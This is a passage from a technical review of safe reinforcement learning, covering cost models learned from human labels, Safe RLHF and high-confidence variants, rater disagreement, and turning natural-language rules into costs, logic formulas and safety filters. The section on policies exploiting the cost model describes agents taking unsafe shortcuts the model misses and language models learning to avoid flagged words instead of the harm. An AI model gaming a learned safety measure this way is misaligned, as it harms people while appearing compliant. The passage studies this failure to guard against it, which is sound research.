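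RLSF also decides which trajectories to show the rater. It groups similar states and counts a state as novel if the labelled data contain nothing from its group. The rater sees a trajectory only if it has at least a set number of novel states. As the agent's behaviour settles, it produces fewer such trajectories, so the rater is automatically shown fewer. In one comparison, this approach did better with about 1,950 trajectories than random selection or selection by the classifier's uncertainty did with 2,000.

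In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF earned roughly 80% or more of the reward that a Lagrangian method earned in its best run with the true cost. In a task where a simple robot had to circle inside a boundary, the robot was outside on 1.9% of steps with RLSF, compared with 11% and 35% with two other methods that received a label for every trajectory. The cost model also transferred to a four-legged robot after the researchers left out measurements of the first robot's own motion. On two tasks, the new robot earned 74% and 83% of the reward it earned with the true cost, and had fewer violations.

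However, all the labels came from a script that read the simulator's true cost, not from people. In 7 of the 14 environments, including three driving scenarios, the script labelled every step. Some obstacles were so small that a label for a longer segment would not locate the collision precisely enough. In the driving scenarios, an untrained car was so unsafe that every longer segment would have been labelled unsafe. One obstacle task used about 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps, or 7.9 million labels. At one label a second, a person would need about 2,200 hours to provide them. The circling task needed only about 890 labels, which a person could manage. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step labels are expensive and that people's answers would be noisier than a script's.

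### Learning the limit as well as the cost

RLSF learns which steps are unsafe, but the designer still sets the limit on their total. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) presents PbCRL, a method that learns both together. Raters compare trajectories and label each one as acceptable or not. PbCRL fixes the limit at zero and trains the cost model to give acceptable trajectories a total cost below zero and unacceptable ones a total above it, so the raters' hidden limit becomes part of the cost.

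This is hard because a constraint on the average depends on the size of each total. Suppose the hidden limit is 20 and a robot makes two kinds of trip.

| | Share of trips | True cost | Learned cost | Learned cost, bad trips raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trip | 80% | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| Bad trip | 20% | 80 | 3 | 9 |
| Average | | 24 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Within the limit? | | No | Yes | No |

The first learned cost ranks the trips correctly and puts each on the right side of zero, but a policy that breaks the true limit still counts as safe under it. Li and colleagues argue that standard training tends to cause this error. It tends to produce a symmetric spread of costs, but true costs often have a long tail because a robot that hits one obstacle is likely to incur more costs soon afterwards.

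The remedy is a *dead zone* of width δ above the limit. For an unacceptable trajectory, training minimises −log σ(C − δ) instead of −log σ(C), which pushes its cost further up. While the agent trains, the method collects a few new labels and adjusts δ so that the model labels as many trajectories unacceptable as the raters do. The adjustment accounts for how often trajectories are unacceptable but not how bad they are, so it corrects the average cost only indirectly.

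The next table gives the average true cost in three simulated navigation tasks, with the reward in brackets. "Standard loss" means the same kind of cost model without the dead zone.

| Task and limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Standard loss | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
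| Button, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

PbCRL stayed within all three limits, while the standard loss exceeded all three. RLSF was far too cautious, which Li and colleagues attribute to overestimated costs. RLSF had done much better on a similar task in its own paper, but that test used a limit of 40 and provided a label for every step.

The width of the dead zone affects how accurate the learned costs are. They were closest to the true costs with δ = 1, while δ = 2 made the agent too cautious. The researchers could make this comparison only because the simulator reports the true cost, which a designer who does not know the constraint would not have. A script produced the 20,000 judgments in each of these tasks. Li and colleagues state that their method assumes consistent, noise-free feedback.

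### Keeping the learned rule readable

Nobody can read a rule off a neural network. If the designer knows the form of the rule but not its numbers, labels can supply just the numbers. The designer writes a formula in signal temporal logic (STL) with a blank in it, such as

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\text{distance to the nearest person}\ge a),$$

and a program looks for the value of a that best matches the labels.

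Suppose the robot's closest approach to a person was 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.6 metres on four trips, and raters call the first two trips unsafe and the last two safe. Any value of a above 0.7 and up to 1.1 agrees with all four labels, so a careful designer would take 1.1, the strictest. A trip with a closest approach of 0.9 metres would be the most useful one to label next, because either answer would halve the range. If the formula has several blanks, the program searches for the combination of values that disagrees with the fewest labels. The agent then trains under the completed formula, raters label some of its new trips, and the program fits the values again.

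A hospital could compare 1.1 metres with its own policy and change the number by hand. People can also spot contradictory labels. If a rater calls a trip at 0.6 metres safe, no value fits all the labels, and somebody can review that trip alongside the one at 0.7. However, participants in Siu's study often approved bad constraints even when the formulas were simple.

The greater weakness is that the designer has to choose the form of the rule. If raters dislike trips where the robot blocks a fire door, a formula about distance cannot express that, and their labels will look inconsistent. A neural network could learn the pattern if the robot's observations include the door.

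### Safe RLHF

The best-known cost models learned from people's judgments are for language models, which are commonly trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model learns to write responses that get a high reward. The prompt is the state, and the whole response is the action.

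Raters who give a single overall preference between responses have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full, well-organised answer is more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked about the two separately in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

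The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, while the harmlessness rankings and the labels train a cost model C. For a pair in which response w is more harmful than response l, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(C_w-C_l)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_wC_w)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_lC_l),$$

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the Bradley–Terry comparison, and the other two tie the zero point to the labels. If a harmful response costs 2 and a harmless one −1, the three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31. Raising both costs by 3 leaves the first term unchanged, but the last one jumps to 2.13 because the harmless response now has a positive cost.

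The constraint that Dai and colleagues wanted was

$$C(y,x)\le 0\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y \text{ the model may give}.$$

They considered this too difficult to guarantee by reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a constraint on the average,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[C(y,x)]+d\le 0,$$

where the designer sets d. A Lagrangian method then maximises the average reward under this constraint.

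Unlike a count of collisions, the learned cost can be negative, so very safe responses offset harmful ones in the average. If 95% of responses have a cost of −3 and the other 5% have a cost of 6, the average is −2.55, and the model satisfies the constraint for any d up to 2.55 even though one response in 20 is harmful. A model could even lower its average by making harmless responses blander, without removing any harmful ones.

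Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and ran three rounds of training. In each round, they collected judgments, trained the reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round on, researchers also red-teamed the model, which means they searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses, and added those prompts to the data.

Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. When people compared the models' responses head to head, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

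The Safe RLHF researchers also tried subtracting the cost from the reward with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one of the two aims, helpfulness and harmlessness, but worsened the other. GPT-4, which judged the comparisons, rated even the middle weights of 1 and 2 below Safe RLHF. Using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, without rankings, made the model much less harmless than the full method did.

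These are the strongest results for a learned cost model, because people supplied the training judgments and also checked the outcome. The test did not cover conversations longer than a single exchange. The method also still requires someone to write a list, in this case of 14 categories. But a category such as "privacy" is far easier to write than a formula, because the raters interpret it case by case.

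### What a high-confidence guarantee covers

Even the constraint on the average holds only approximately in Safe RLHF, because training estimates the average from samples. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. It sets aside some of the prompts.
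2. It trains the language model on the rest under a deliberately strict constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.
3. It collects the trained model's responses to the m prompts it set aside, scores them with the cost model, and calculates an upper bound on the true average,

$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t comes from Student's t-distribution.

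4. It releases the model only if U is at most 0. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the average cost is −0.10, the standard deviation is 3, and the designer accepts an error probability δ of 10%. With 4,000 prompts, U is about −0.04 and the model passes, but with 1,000 prompts, U is about 0.02 and it fails.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of releasing a model whose true average cost is above the limit is at most δ. The proof treats the sample average as normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large test. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but Chittepu and colleagues point out that harmful prompts may become more common after release, or users may reword them to avoid detection.

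The guarantee limits the average score that the cost model assigns. It does not limit the share of harmful responses or ensure that the scores are right. It also does not mean that 90% of released models are safe, because if training always produced bad models, up to 10% of them would pass and every released model would be bad.

Training a cost model only on comparisons does not make zero the border between what raters call safe and unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues train theirs this way, dropping the label terms because they think these artificially inflate the costs of harmful responses and deflate those of harmless ones. But subtracting 5 from every cost leaves a comparison-only loss unchanged, and a language model with an average cost of 3 would then have an average of −2 and could pass.

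In 30 runs with δ set to 10%, HC-RLHF never released a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 9.5%, 30 runs without a failure would still occur about one time in 20, so the results are consistent with the guarantee but don't test it severely. Every candidate passed, so the runs include no case of the test rejecting a bad model. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

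Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, look for a guarantee in the training objective instead. They replace the changing Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty λ that applies only to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The delivery robot shows how this differs from an ordinary penalty. If it takes the fast route on a share p of its trips, its score is

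$$6+4p-\lambda\max(0,\;0.03p-0.01).$$

For any λ above about 133, the best choice is p = 1/3, the same as under the constraint. A penalty on every collision could not make that mixture the only best choice. More generally, if rewards lie between 0 and R, a penalty of at least R/ε ensures that the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than ε. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ without calculating R, and training may not find the best policy. They also state that their constraint applies only to the average, not to each response.

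### When raters disagree

In Dai and colleagues' study, crowdworkers who judged safety and helpfulness separately agreed with each other 66.53% of the time about safety and 69% about helpfulness. Agreement was 61.65% among others who gave one overall preference. Asking separate questions therefore helped, but the crowdworkers still often disagreed.

A cost model converts disagreement among raters into a number. If 30% of raters call a behaviour unsafe, the cost that best fits their labels is log(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, which is below zero, so the behaviour counts as safe. A limit of zero on each item is therefore in effect a majority vote, even if nobody chose that rule. The majority can be wrong, for example when the robot has parked on a ramp and the 30% are the raters who use wheelchairs. The designer could require a cost below −2.2, so that fewer than 10% of raters object, but would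 then be choosing the limit by hand again.

Raters may also want different things while agreeing about safety. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study preferences that mix each person's own unstated goals with a shared wish to avoid certain states. They model the shared part as a penalty K for every unsafe step. If a trajectory has L steps and no personal goal is worth more than r points per step in either direction, then

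$$K>2Lr$$

ensures that every rater prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited data then learns the same preference. With 100 steps and at most 1 point per step, K must be above 200. The condition is plausible for hitting a person, which no saving of time would justify. It's less plausible for driving slightly too close to the car in front, a risk that many drivers accept to save time.

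The model also learns people's personal goals, especially those of whoever supplied the most data. In one test, the majority wanted a simulated robot to stand still and supplied ten times as many preferences as the others, who wanted it to run. The learned reward was higher for safe behaviour than for unsafe behaviour, but too high for standing still. Combined with the reward for a new task that needs speed, it would slow the robot down for reasons unrelated to safety.

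Lin and Brown therefore learn a set of skills that match the different raters' preferences, and then train a second policy to choose among the skills using only the new task's reward, without adding the learned reward to it. All the raters avoided unsafe states, so every skill should avoid them too. Lin and Brown report much lower safety costs than from training on the task reward alone, with task performance similar to that of methods given the true safety signal. The approach also coped better when one rater supplied most of the data. But it relies on the raters agreeing about what is unsafe, so it would not settle the argument about the ramp.

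Pandit and colleagues leave less room for disagreement by using a fixed labelling policy, which counts any response that could help someone do harm as unsafe, whatever the user's intentions. Raters are then likely to agree more often, but whoever writes the policy is again specifying the constraint.

### Hazards that nobody has labelled

A cost model may not assign a high cost to a danger unlike anything in its training data. Raters who label randomly chosen trajectories may never see a rare hazard. If a hazard occurs in one of every 10,000 trajectories, raters who label 20,000 will see it only twice on average, which may be too few examples for a network to learn from.

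Choosing what to label can improve these odds. RLSF selects trajectories with novel states, so raters would see many unusual trajectories, however rare. But it can detect only novelty that the agent can observe. If a robot cannot sense temperature, a cup of boiling water looks the same as a cup of cold water, so the first trajectory with a hot cup does not count as novel. The agent must also have already encountered the hazard for a rater to see it.

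Red-teaming goes further because people search for failures on purpose. Dai and colleagues found prompts that exposed weaknesses the original data did not cover. This is fairly easy with a language model, since a harmful response in a test hurts nobody, but researchers cannot stage every dangerous situation on a hospital ward.

A final test like HC-RLHF's adds little protection here. A test with 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of containing no case of a hazard that affects one prompt in 10,000. If one case appears and the cost model assigns it a cost of 20, the average cost rises by only 0.005.

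### Policies that exploit the cost model

An agent that maximises reward looks for fast or high-reward behaviour that the cost model allows, and the model allows some of that behaviour by mistake. Suppose a robot has 100 unsafe shortcuts, all quicker than any safe route, and the cost model recognises 98% of unsafe routes. If its mistakes are independent, there is an 87% chance that it classifies at least one shortcut as safe. If it does, an agent that finds the quickest permitted route will take an unsafe shortcut every time, even though a test on randomly chosen unsafe routes would have shown an error rate of only 2%.

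Li and colleagues' results show the effect of such errors, though they do not show agents deliberately exploiting them. Agents trained with the standard loss satisfied the learned constraint but exceeded the true limit by 20 to 35%. This is a specification failure, even though the faulty constraint was learned rather than written by a person.

Pandit and colleagues find that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts too much to single words. In one example, a user asked how a character in a novel might pick a lock, and the response was advice to call a locksmith or wait. People labelled this response safe, but the cost model classed it as unsafe. It also classed a refusal containing the words "dangerous and unethical" as unsafe. The cost model can class harmful responses as safe when they avoid such words, so a language model trained against it could learn to avoid the words instead of the harm.

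They partly blame the comparisons. With k responses to a prompt, raters produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the comparisons might outweigh the labels and give a harmless response a cost above zero just because another response was safer. But the loss Dai and colleagues wrote includes both responses' labels with every comparison, so this argument doesn't fit it. If the rankings and labels agree, a flexible enough network can satisfy both. Still, Dai and colleagues' cost model for all three rounds gave the right safety label to only about 86% of test responses.

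Pandit and colleagues train a cost model on labels alone and report about 92% agreement with human judgments. People preferred the resulting language model to existing models in about 60% of comparisons. Dai and colleagues had found that a classifier worked less well as a cost model than a model trained with rankings. The two studies used different data and training methods, so their results do not show whether rankings help or hurt.

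One defence is to keep collecting human judgments as the policy changes. When Li and colleagues used only labels collected in advance, the average cost in the Goal task was 22.7, above the limit of 20. When they also collected labels during training, it was 18.5. Safe RLHF's three rounds serve the same purpose. Another defence, used in HC-RLHF, is to penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point. The penalty makes the language model less likely to exploit errors in the cost model, but it also limits how much the language model can improve.

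Repeated labelling corrects underrated dangers better than overrated ones. Chirra and colleagues explain that if the cost model underrates the danger of an area, the agent goes there, a rater labels the result and the model improves. If the model overrates the danger, the agent stays away and never produces the evidence that would correct it. Agents in their tests became too cautious when the program kept only recent labels. Overrating the danger of a safe corridor wastes a robot's time, but a robot that enters a dangerous corridor because its cost was underrated may hurt somebody before a rater sees the trajectory.

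## Stating constraints in natural language

Labels cannot correct a robot that wrongly avoids a safe corridor, but a nurse could, by telling it "You can use the east corridor." A sentence can also forbid something the robot has never tried, and people can write one without knowing temporal logic or how to program a cost function. But safe learning algorithms need numbers or formulas, so a model has to convert the sentence, and the conversion can lose some of the meaning.

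### One sentence, three designs

Suppose the staff tell a hospital robot, "Once you've been in the isolation ward, stay out of the kitchen." Researchers have built three kinds of system that could use this sentence.

A *language-to-cost* system takes the sentence and a record of what the robot has done, and outputs a cost for each step. The cost should be 1 for every step in the kitchen after a visit to the ward, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary constrained algorithm can then train on these costs. The system can easily get the order of events wrong. A model that relies mainly on the word "kitchen" would penalise every kitchen visit, and one that reverses the order would penalise going from the kitchen to the ward but not the dangerous trip from the ward to the kitchen.

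A *language-to-logic* system translates the sentence into a formula, which a shield can enforce:

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\text{ward}\rightarrow\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{kitchen}).$$

If the translation leaves out the outer "always", the formula applies only to a robot that starts in the ward. Even with the right formula, someone still has to decide whether the labelling function should count the entrance lobby as part of the ward.

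A *scene-judging* system compares the current camera image with a description of the danger and returns a score. The score doesn't reflect what happened earlier, because a picture of a robot in a kitchen looks the same wherever the robot has been.

None of these systems can recover what the staff left out. The staff presumably meant the ban to end once somebody had disinfected the robot, but a system that follows their words exactly will keep it out of the kitchen forever. They also didn't mention the dining room, where the robot could spread infection just as easily. If the robot went there, that would be a specification failure, because it would still be obeying the sentence.

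### HazardWorld

Language-to-cost research has a common starting point in HazardWorld, a benchmark from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*. It has a grid world with lava, water and grass, and a simulated robot in a version of Safety Gym. At the start of each episode, the agent receives one English sentence of one of three types:

- A *budgetary* constraint limits how often the agent may enter some kind of square, such as lava at most five times.
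- A *relational* constraint sets a minimum distance from something.
- A *sequential* constraint forbids something only after another event, such as walking on water after walking on grass.

Paid online workers wrote 984 sentences for the grid and 2,381 for the robot. Each worker saw a picture of the environment and the details of one constraint, then described that constraint in words. The researchers therefore had the cost function before the sentence. A hospital would have only the sentence, and no correct cost function to check the model's interpretation against.

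Yang and colleagues' agent has two parts, a *constraint interpreter* and a policy network. The interpreter reads the sentence and the 7-by-7 patch of grid the agent can see. For each cell, it estimates the probability ŷ that something forbidden is there. These estimates form a map called the constraint mask. The interpreter also estimates the threshold ĥ, the number of violations the sentence allows. For sequential constraints, it also has a memory of where the agent has been. The policy network receives the mask, the threshold, and a running tally of how far the agent's violations are above or below the threshold.

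To train the interpreter, the researchers let an agent wander at random and used the true cost function to work out the correct mask y and threshold h. Training minimises

$$-\big[y\log\hat y+(1-y)\log(1-\hat y)\big]\quad\text{and}\quad(h-\hat h)^2,$$

with the first expression averaged over the cells. The researchers then trained the policy by projection-based constrained policy optimisation, using the interpreter's costs instead of the true ones. Suppose a sentence allows five steps on lava and the interpreter estimates 4.8. After three such steps, the running total is 3 − 4.8 = −1.8. The policy network also receives the threshold rounded down to 4, so a small error of this kind makes the agent slightly more cautious.

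In the tests, the agent faced new maps, new sentences and a changed reward, and it received no cost signal. In the grid, collecting a key had earned 3 points during training but lost 3 in the tests. Yang and colleagues report up to 11 times the reward of existing approaches, and up to 1.8 times fewer violations. One of those approaches fed the sentence and the observation into a single network, which mostly failed to transfer what it had learned about constraints to the new task. The two-part agent could also obey several sentences at once, because the researchers could add the sentences' masks together. Yang and colleagues still describe the benchmark as far from solved.

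The test sentences were new, but they expressed the same constraints the agent had been trained on. The test therefore shows that the interpreter can recognise a familiar rule in different words, not that it can understand a new rule. To train the interpreter, the designer must still write a cost function for every kind of sentence, which is the work that natural language was supposed to avoid.

### Predicting violations without a true cost

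Language models trained on large amounts of text already have some knowledge of what a sentence means. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, used two of them to avoid the true cost altogether:

1. GPT-3.5 shortens the constraint to a plain statement of what it forbids.
2. A smaller model converts this statement into a list of numbers, a vector $h_c$, so that statements with similar meanings get similar vectors.
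3. A program describes the agent's current situation in words, using templates, and the smaller model converts the description into a vector $h_o$.
4. The predicted cost is 1 if the two vectors are similar enough, and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat c=1\iff\frac{h_c\cdot h_o}{\lVert h_c\rVert\,\lVert h_o\rVert}>T.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. If the constraint forbids walking on lava and the description is "the agent walks on lava", the similarity should be high.

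The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on pairs of constraints, labeled by whether they forbade the same thing. This raised the share of violations that the method caught from 86.6% to 98.0%. Of the steps it flagged, 89.8% were real violations. For every 100 real violations, it therefore missed 2 and raised about 11 false alarms. False alarms make an agent cautious, and Lou and colleagues suggest that this is why their agents were sometimes safer than agents trained with the true cost.

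Shortening the sentence first also reduced violations. On a map filled with lava except for one winding path, the agent broke the constraint 3.2 times per episode with this step and 6.8 times without it. Asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether the agent had broken the constraint worked less well than the full method. Both models are now old, so asking a current one might work better than the full method.

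The method needs no true cost, but the designer still has to write the templates, and a program has to detect that the agent is on lava before it can put this into words. If the templates never mention noise, no description will match the sentence "Be quiet near the patients". The designer also has to choose T, which was 0.4 in the grid and 0.55 for the robot, and that choice is hard to check without some known violations. Because the method evaluates each step separately, it cannot apply a rule about the isolation ward and the kitchen.

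### Spreading the cost over a trajectory

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, address the problem of history by comparing the sentence with everything the agent has done so far in the episode. In their method, TTCT, one network converts the sentence into a vector and another does the same for the agent's sequence of observations and actions. Training pulls each sentence's vector towards the vectors of trajectories that violate it and pushes apart the vectors of sentences and trajectories that don't match. A further loss term makes the similarity high at the step where the violation happens and low at every earlier step.

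This detects a violation, but too late to avoid it. TTCT therefore also assigns part of the cost to earlier steps. One part of the network predicts a total cost from the sentence alone, and another predicts a cost for each step before the violation. Training only requires the step costs to add up to the total. How the cost is divided among the steps depends on how similar the trajectory is to the sentence at each point. In one example, the sentence forbade stepping on grass after touching lava. The method assigned a fairly large cost to touching the lava, which was allowed but made stepping on grass a violation, and small, rising costs as the agent walked towards grass.

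Dong and colleagues wrote over 200 constraints, including some that need arithmetic. In one, the agent has 20 health points, loses 3 for each step on lava and 2 for each step on grass, and must not die. An episode ended as soon as the agent broke its constraint. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended this way for three constrained algorithms.

| Task and algorithm | True cost | Predicted cost, violations only | Predicted cost, spread over steps |
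|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Lagrangian | 61 | 56 | 28 |
| Grid, Lagrangian with PID controller | 40 | 52 | 28 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58 | 43 | 48 |
| Robot, Lagrangian | 26 | 35 | 19 |
| Robot, Lagrangian with PID controller | 35 | 29 | 11 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 41 | 23 | 10 |

An agent that ignored the constraints broke them in 88% of episodes in the grid and 32% in the robot task. In every row of the results, agents using the full method had fewer violations than agents using the true cost, and earned similar or higher rewards.

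The predicted cost may have worked better than the true one because it gave the agent early warnings. The true cost in these tests was 0 until the moment of violation, when it became 1, so it gave no warning. The third column supports this explanation, because without the early warnings the advantage over the true cost was small or absent in several rows. A hand-written cost that rose as the danger grew would be a fairer comparison, and the method might not beat it.

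The detector caught about 98% of violations, but roughly one alarm in five was false, and it was less accurate on very long trajectories. Dong and colleagues also generated their training sentences with a program that analyses trajectories and describes them using templates, so their method has the same hidden drawback as Lou and colleagues'. An agent that breaks its constraint in 28% of episodes is also far from safe, regardless of how it compares with other agents.

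### Translating English into temporal logic

A formula is easier to inspect than a cost from a neural network, and if the formula is correct, a shield or other controller can provably enforce it. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models produce the correct formula.

They generated 897 different formulas at random and rewrote 578 of them in a logically equivalent form. A rule-based program turned all 1,475 formulas into stilted English, such as "always φ holds", and three language models paraphrased each result. The models under test then translated the sentences back into logic. A translation counted as correct if a checking program found that exactly the same sequences of events satisfied it and the original formula. The table gives the percentage correct when the prompt included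 a few examples. VLTL is an older benchmark with much less variety.

| Model | New benchmark | VLTL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.0 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.4 | 73.8 |
| Mistral Medium | 53.5 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.7 | 69.0 |

Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer and had more nested time operators. Some of the random formulas were far more complicated than most safety rules, so the new benchmark may understate how well the models would do on a real rulebook. But Greenman's study found that people also have trouble with this task, even with much simpler formulas.

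If each of ten rules had an independent 69% chance of being translated correctly, all ten would be correct about 2% of the time. Even at 95% per rule, all ten would be correct only about 60% of the time.

Earlier work reported accuracies of 95% to 100% on VLTL. Bayat and colleagues point out that VLTL's many sentences come from only 43 formula patterns, with the names and wording changed. Their own VLTL percentages match what one would get by counting each of its 42 distinct formulas once, so repeated patterns may explain part of the gap.

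Some of the errors came from the English sentences that the models were given to translate. The researchers reviewed every paraphrase that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points. Language models had written the original paraphrases with instructions to preserve the meaning, so even rewording a sentence in English can lose its meaning. The review was likely to raise the scores because it covered only sentences that every model had failed on.

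All these formulas also used placeholders such as "prop1" in place of real events. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), which introduced VLTL, found that accuracy dropped severely when a system also had to link the words to conditions in a particular environment. The hospital needs that link because "been in the isolation ward" has to correspond to something the robot can detect.

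*LTLGuard* (2026) can help small models write better formulas by restricting them to valid syntax and showing them relevant examples. The models with the least knowledge of temporal logic improved the most. The restriction prevents malformed formulas, but it would not catch a formula that drops the outer "always" from the kitchen rule, because that formula is also valid.

Bayat and colleagues' program translates the formula back into English by the same fixed rules and asks the user to confirm the translation before it builds a controller. This check would catch a formula about the wrong room. It would help less with the ward that needs disinfecting, because the program translates the strong "until" simply as "until". The staff would probably approve the sentence without realising that the formula also requires somebody to clean the ward.

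### Language-conditioned safety filters

A robot working in a home or hospital may get a new instruction when there is no time to retrain it. A safety filter keeps the robot's existing controller and changes only the actions that would break the instruction. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) built one for wheeled robots.

GPT-4o first fills in a short form with the type of constraint, the object it concerns, a minimum distance, and limits on speed and turning. A vision system then finds the object and keeps track of its position in three dimensions. Before each movement, the filter simulates many possible sequences of controls over the next few moments and calculates

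$$V=\max_{\text{controls}}\;\min_{k}\;l(x_k),$$

where l(x) measures how far the state x is from breaking any constraint. V is therefore the smallest margin along the safest path it can find. One version of the filter lets the planned action through if the margin along its predicted path stays above 0.25, and otherwise takes the first action on the safest path.

Feng and colleagues tested the filter in 12 simulated environments, with five trials for each instruction. The robot obeyed instructions such as "Move slowly near the sofa" in 93% of trials, compared with 17% with a filter that only avoided collisions. It never broke rules against entering an area or passing under something. When given vague instructions such as "Be extra careful near stairs", the robot obeyed in all ten trials but reached its goal in only six, because it sometimes became too cautious to move on.

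GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. Asking is a sensible response to an unclear rule, and the finished form is short enough for a nurse to read. However, "slowly" does not give a number, so the language model has to choose the safety limit, a decision that is hard even for engineers, as earlier sections explain. In another case, the instruction was only a warning that fruit can fall from trees, and the model had to work out what the robot should avoid.

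The simulations assumed perfect sensors and exact knowledge of the robot's position. Feng and colleagues also tried the filter on a real robot in a cluttered office, where the robot obeyed the instruction "Don't go under the standing desk". One successful test does not show how often the filter would fail. The researchers give no formal guarantee, and if the vision system misses the desk, the filter will not enforce the instruction. The form also has no field for past events, so it cannot represent the kitchen rule unless somebody adds one.

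*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends the idea to robot arms. In a block-stacking task, the filter guided the arm to the block named in the constraint at least 80% of the time in all but one setting. The robot completed the whole stack much less often, usually because it failed after reaching the right block. In another test with two objects in the scene, only one was named as an obstacle. The filter treated them differently, so it was not simply avoiding everything.

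### Judging the scene directly

Models that learn from pictures and captions could make the conversion simpler still. CLIP, for example, scores how well an image matches a sentence. A designer could write "the car is about to crash into the barrier" and have CLIP score each camera frame against it. Ordinary collision costs stay at zero until the crash, so a score that rose beforehand would be valuable. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested whether the score rises before a crash.

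They added two CLIP scores to a standard Lagrangian method without changing the true cost. A score for descriptions of good driving gave the agent a small bonus reward, scaled by how clearly CLIP separated good descriptions from bad. A score for descriptions of danger entered the update of the Lagrange multiplier, which rises or falls according to

$$(J_C-d)+\eta\,(\bar c-0.5),$$

where $\bar c$ is the average danger score over an epoch, a training period of 20,000 steps, and η sets its weight.

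The main tests used the driving simulator MetaDrive in three settings, with denser traffic and larger maps in the harder ones. The cost limit was 25 per episode, and an episode counted as catastrophic if its cost exceeded 100. The table also includes Bullet, a simulator in which a car must reach a goal among obstacles. Changes are in percentage points.

| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophic episodes without CLIP | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change |
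|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive, medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive, hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

CLIP did help in the hard setting, where nine of ten matched pairs of runs had fewer catastrophes with it and average reward rose from −653 to −468. But the size of the effect is uncertain. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated the training with the same settings, the catastrophe rate in the hard setting differed by 8.2 percentage points between the two sets of runs, not far short of the 12.2-point improvement. Some agents may also have become safer by doing less, since 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

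In the easy setting, all three runs had more catastrophes with CLIP, and average reward fell from −307 to −845. Three runs are too few for Tetteh and Fleming's strictest statistical test to confirm the harm, and they did not find its cause. But a designer who had tested only the hard setting would have missed the harm.

They looked for early warnings in a different simulator, a walled racing track. They measured how well each CLIP score separated the steps before a collision from other steps, using windows of 1 to 40 steps. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and a useful warning would be well above that. All 96 values were below 0.5, so the scores were on average lower before collisions. A falling score probably could not serve as the warning either, because much of the drop disappeared when they compared steps only within the same episode. The danger score also correlated nearly equally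 with the cost ten steps earlier and the cost twenty steps later, which suggests that it contained no information about timing. They did not run this test in MetaDrive, so CLIP might still have given some warning there.

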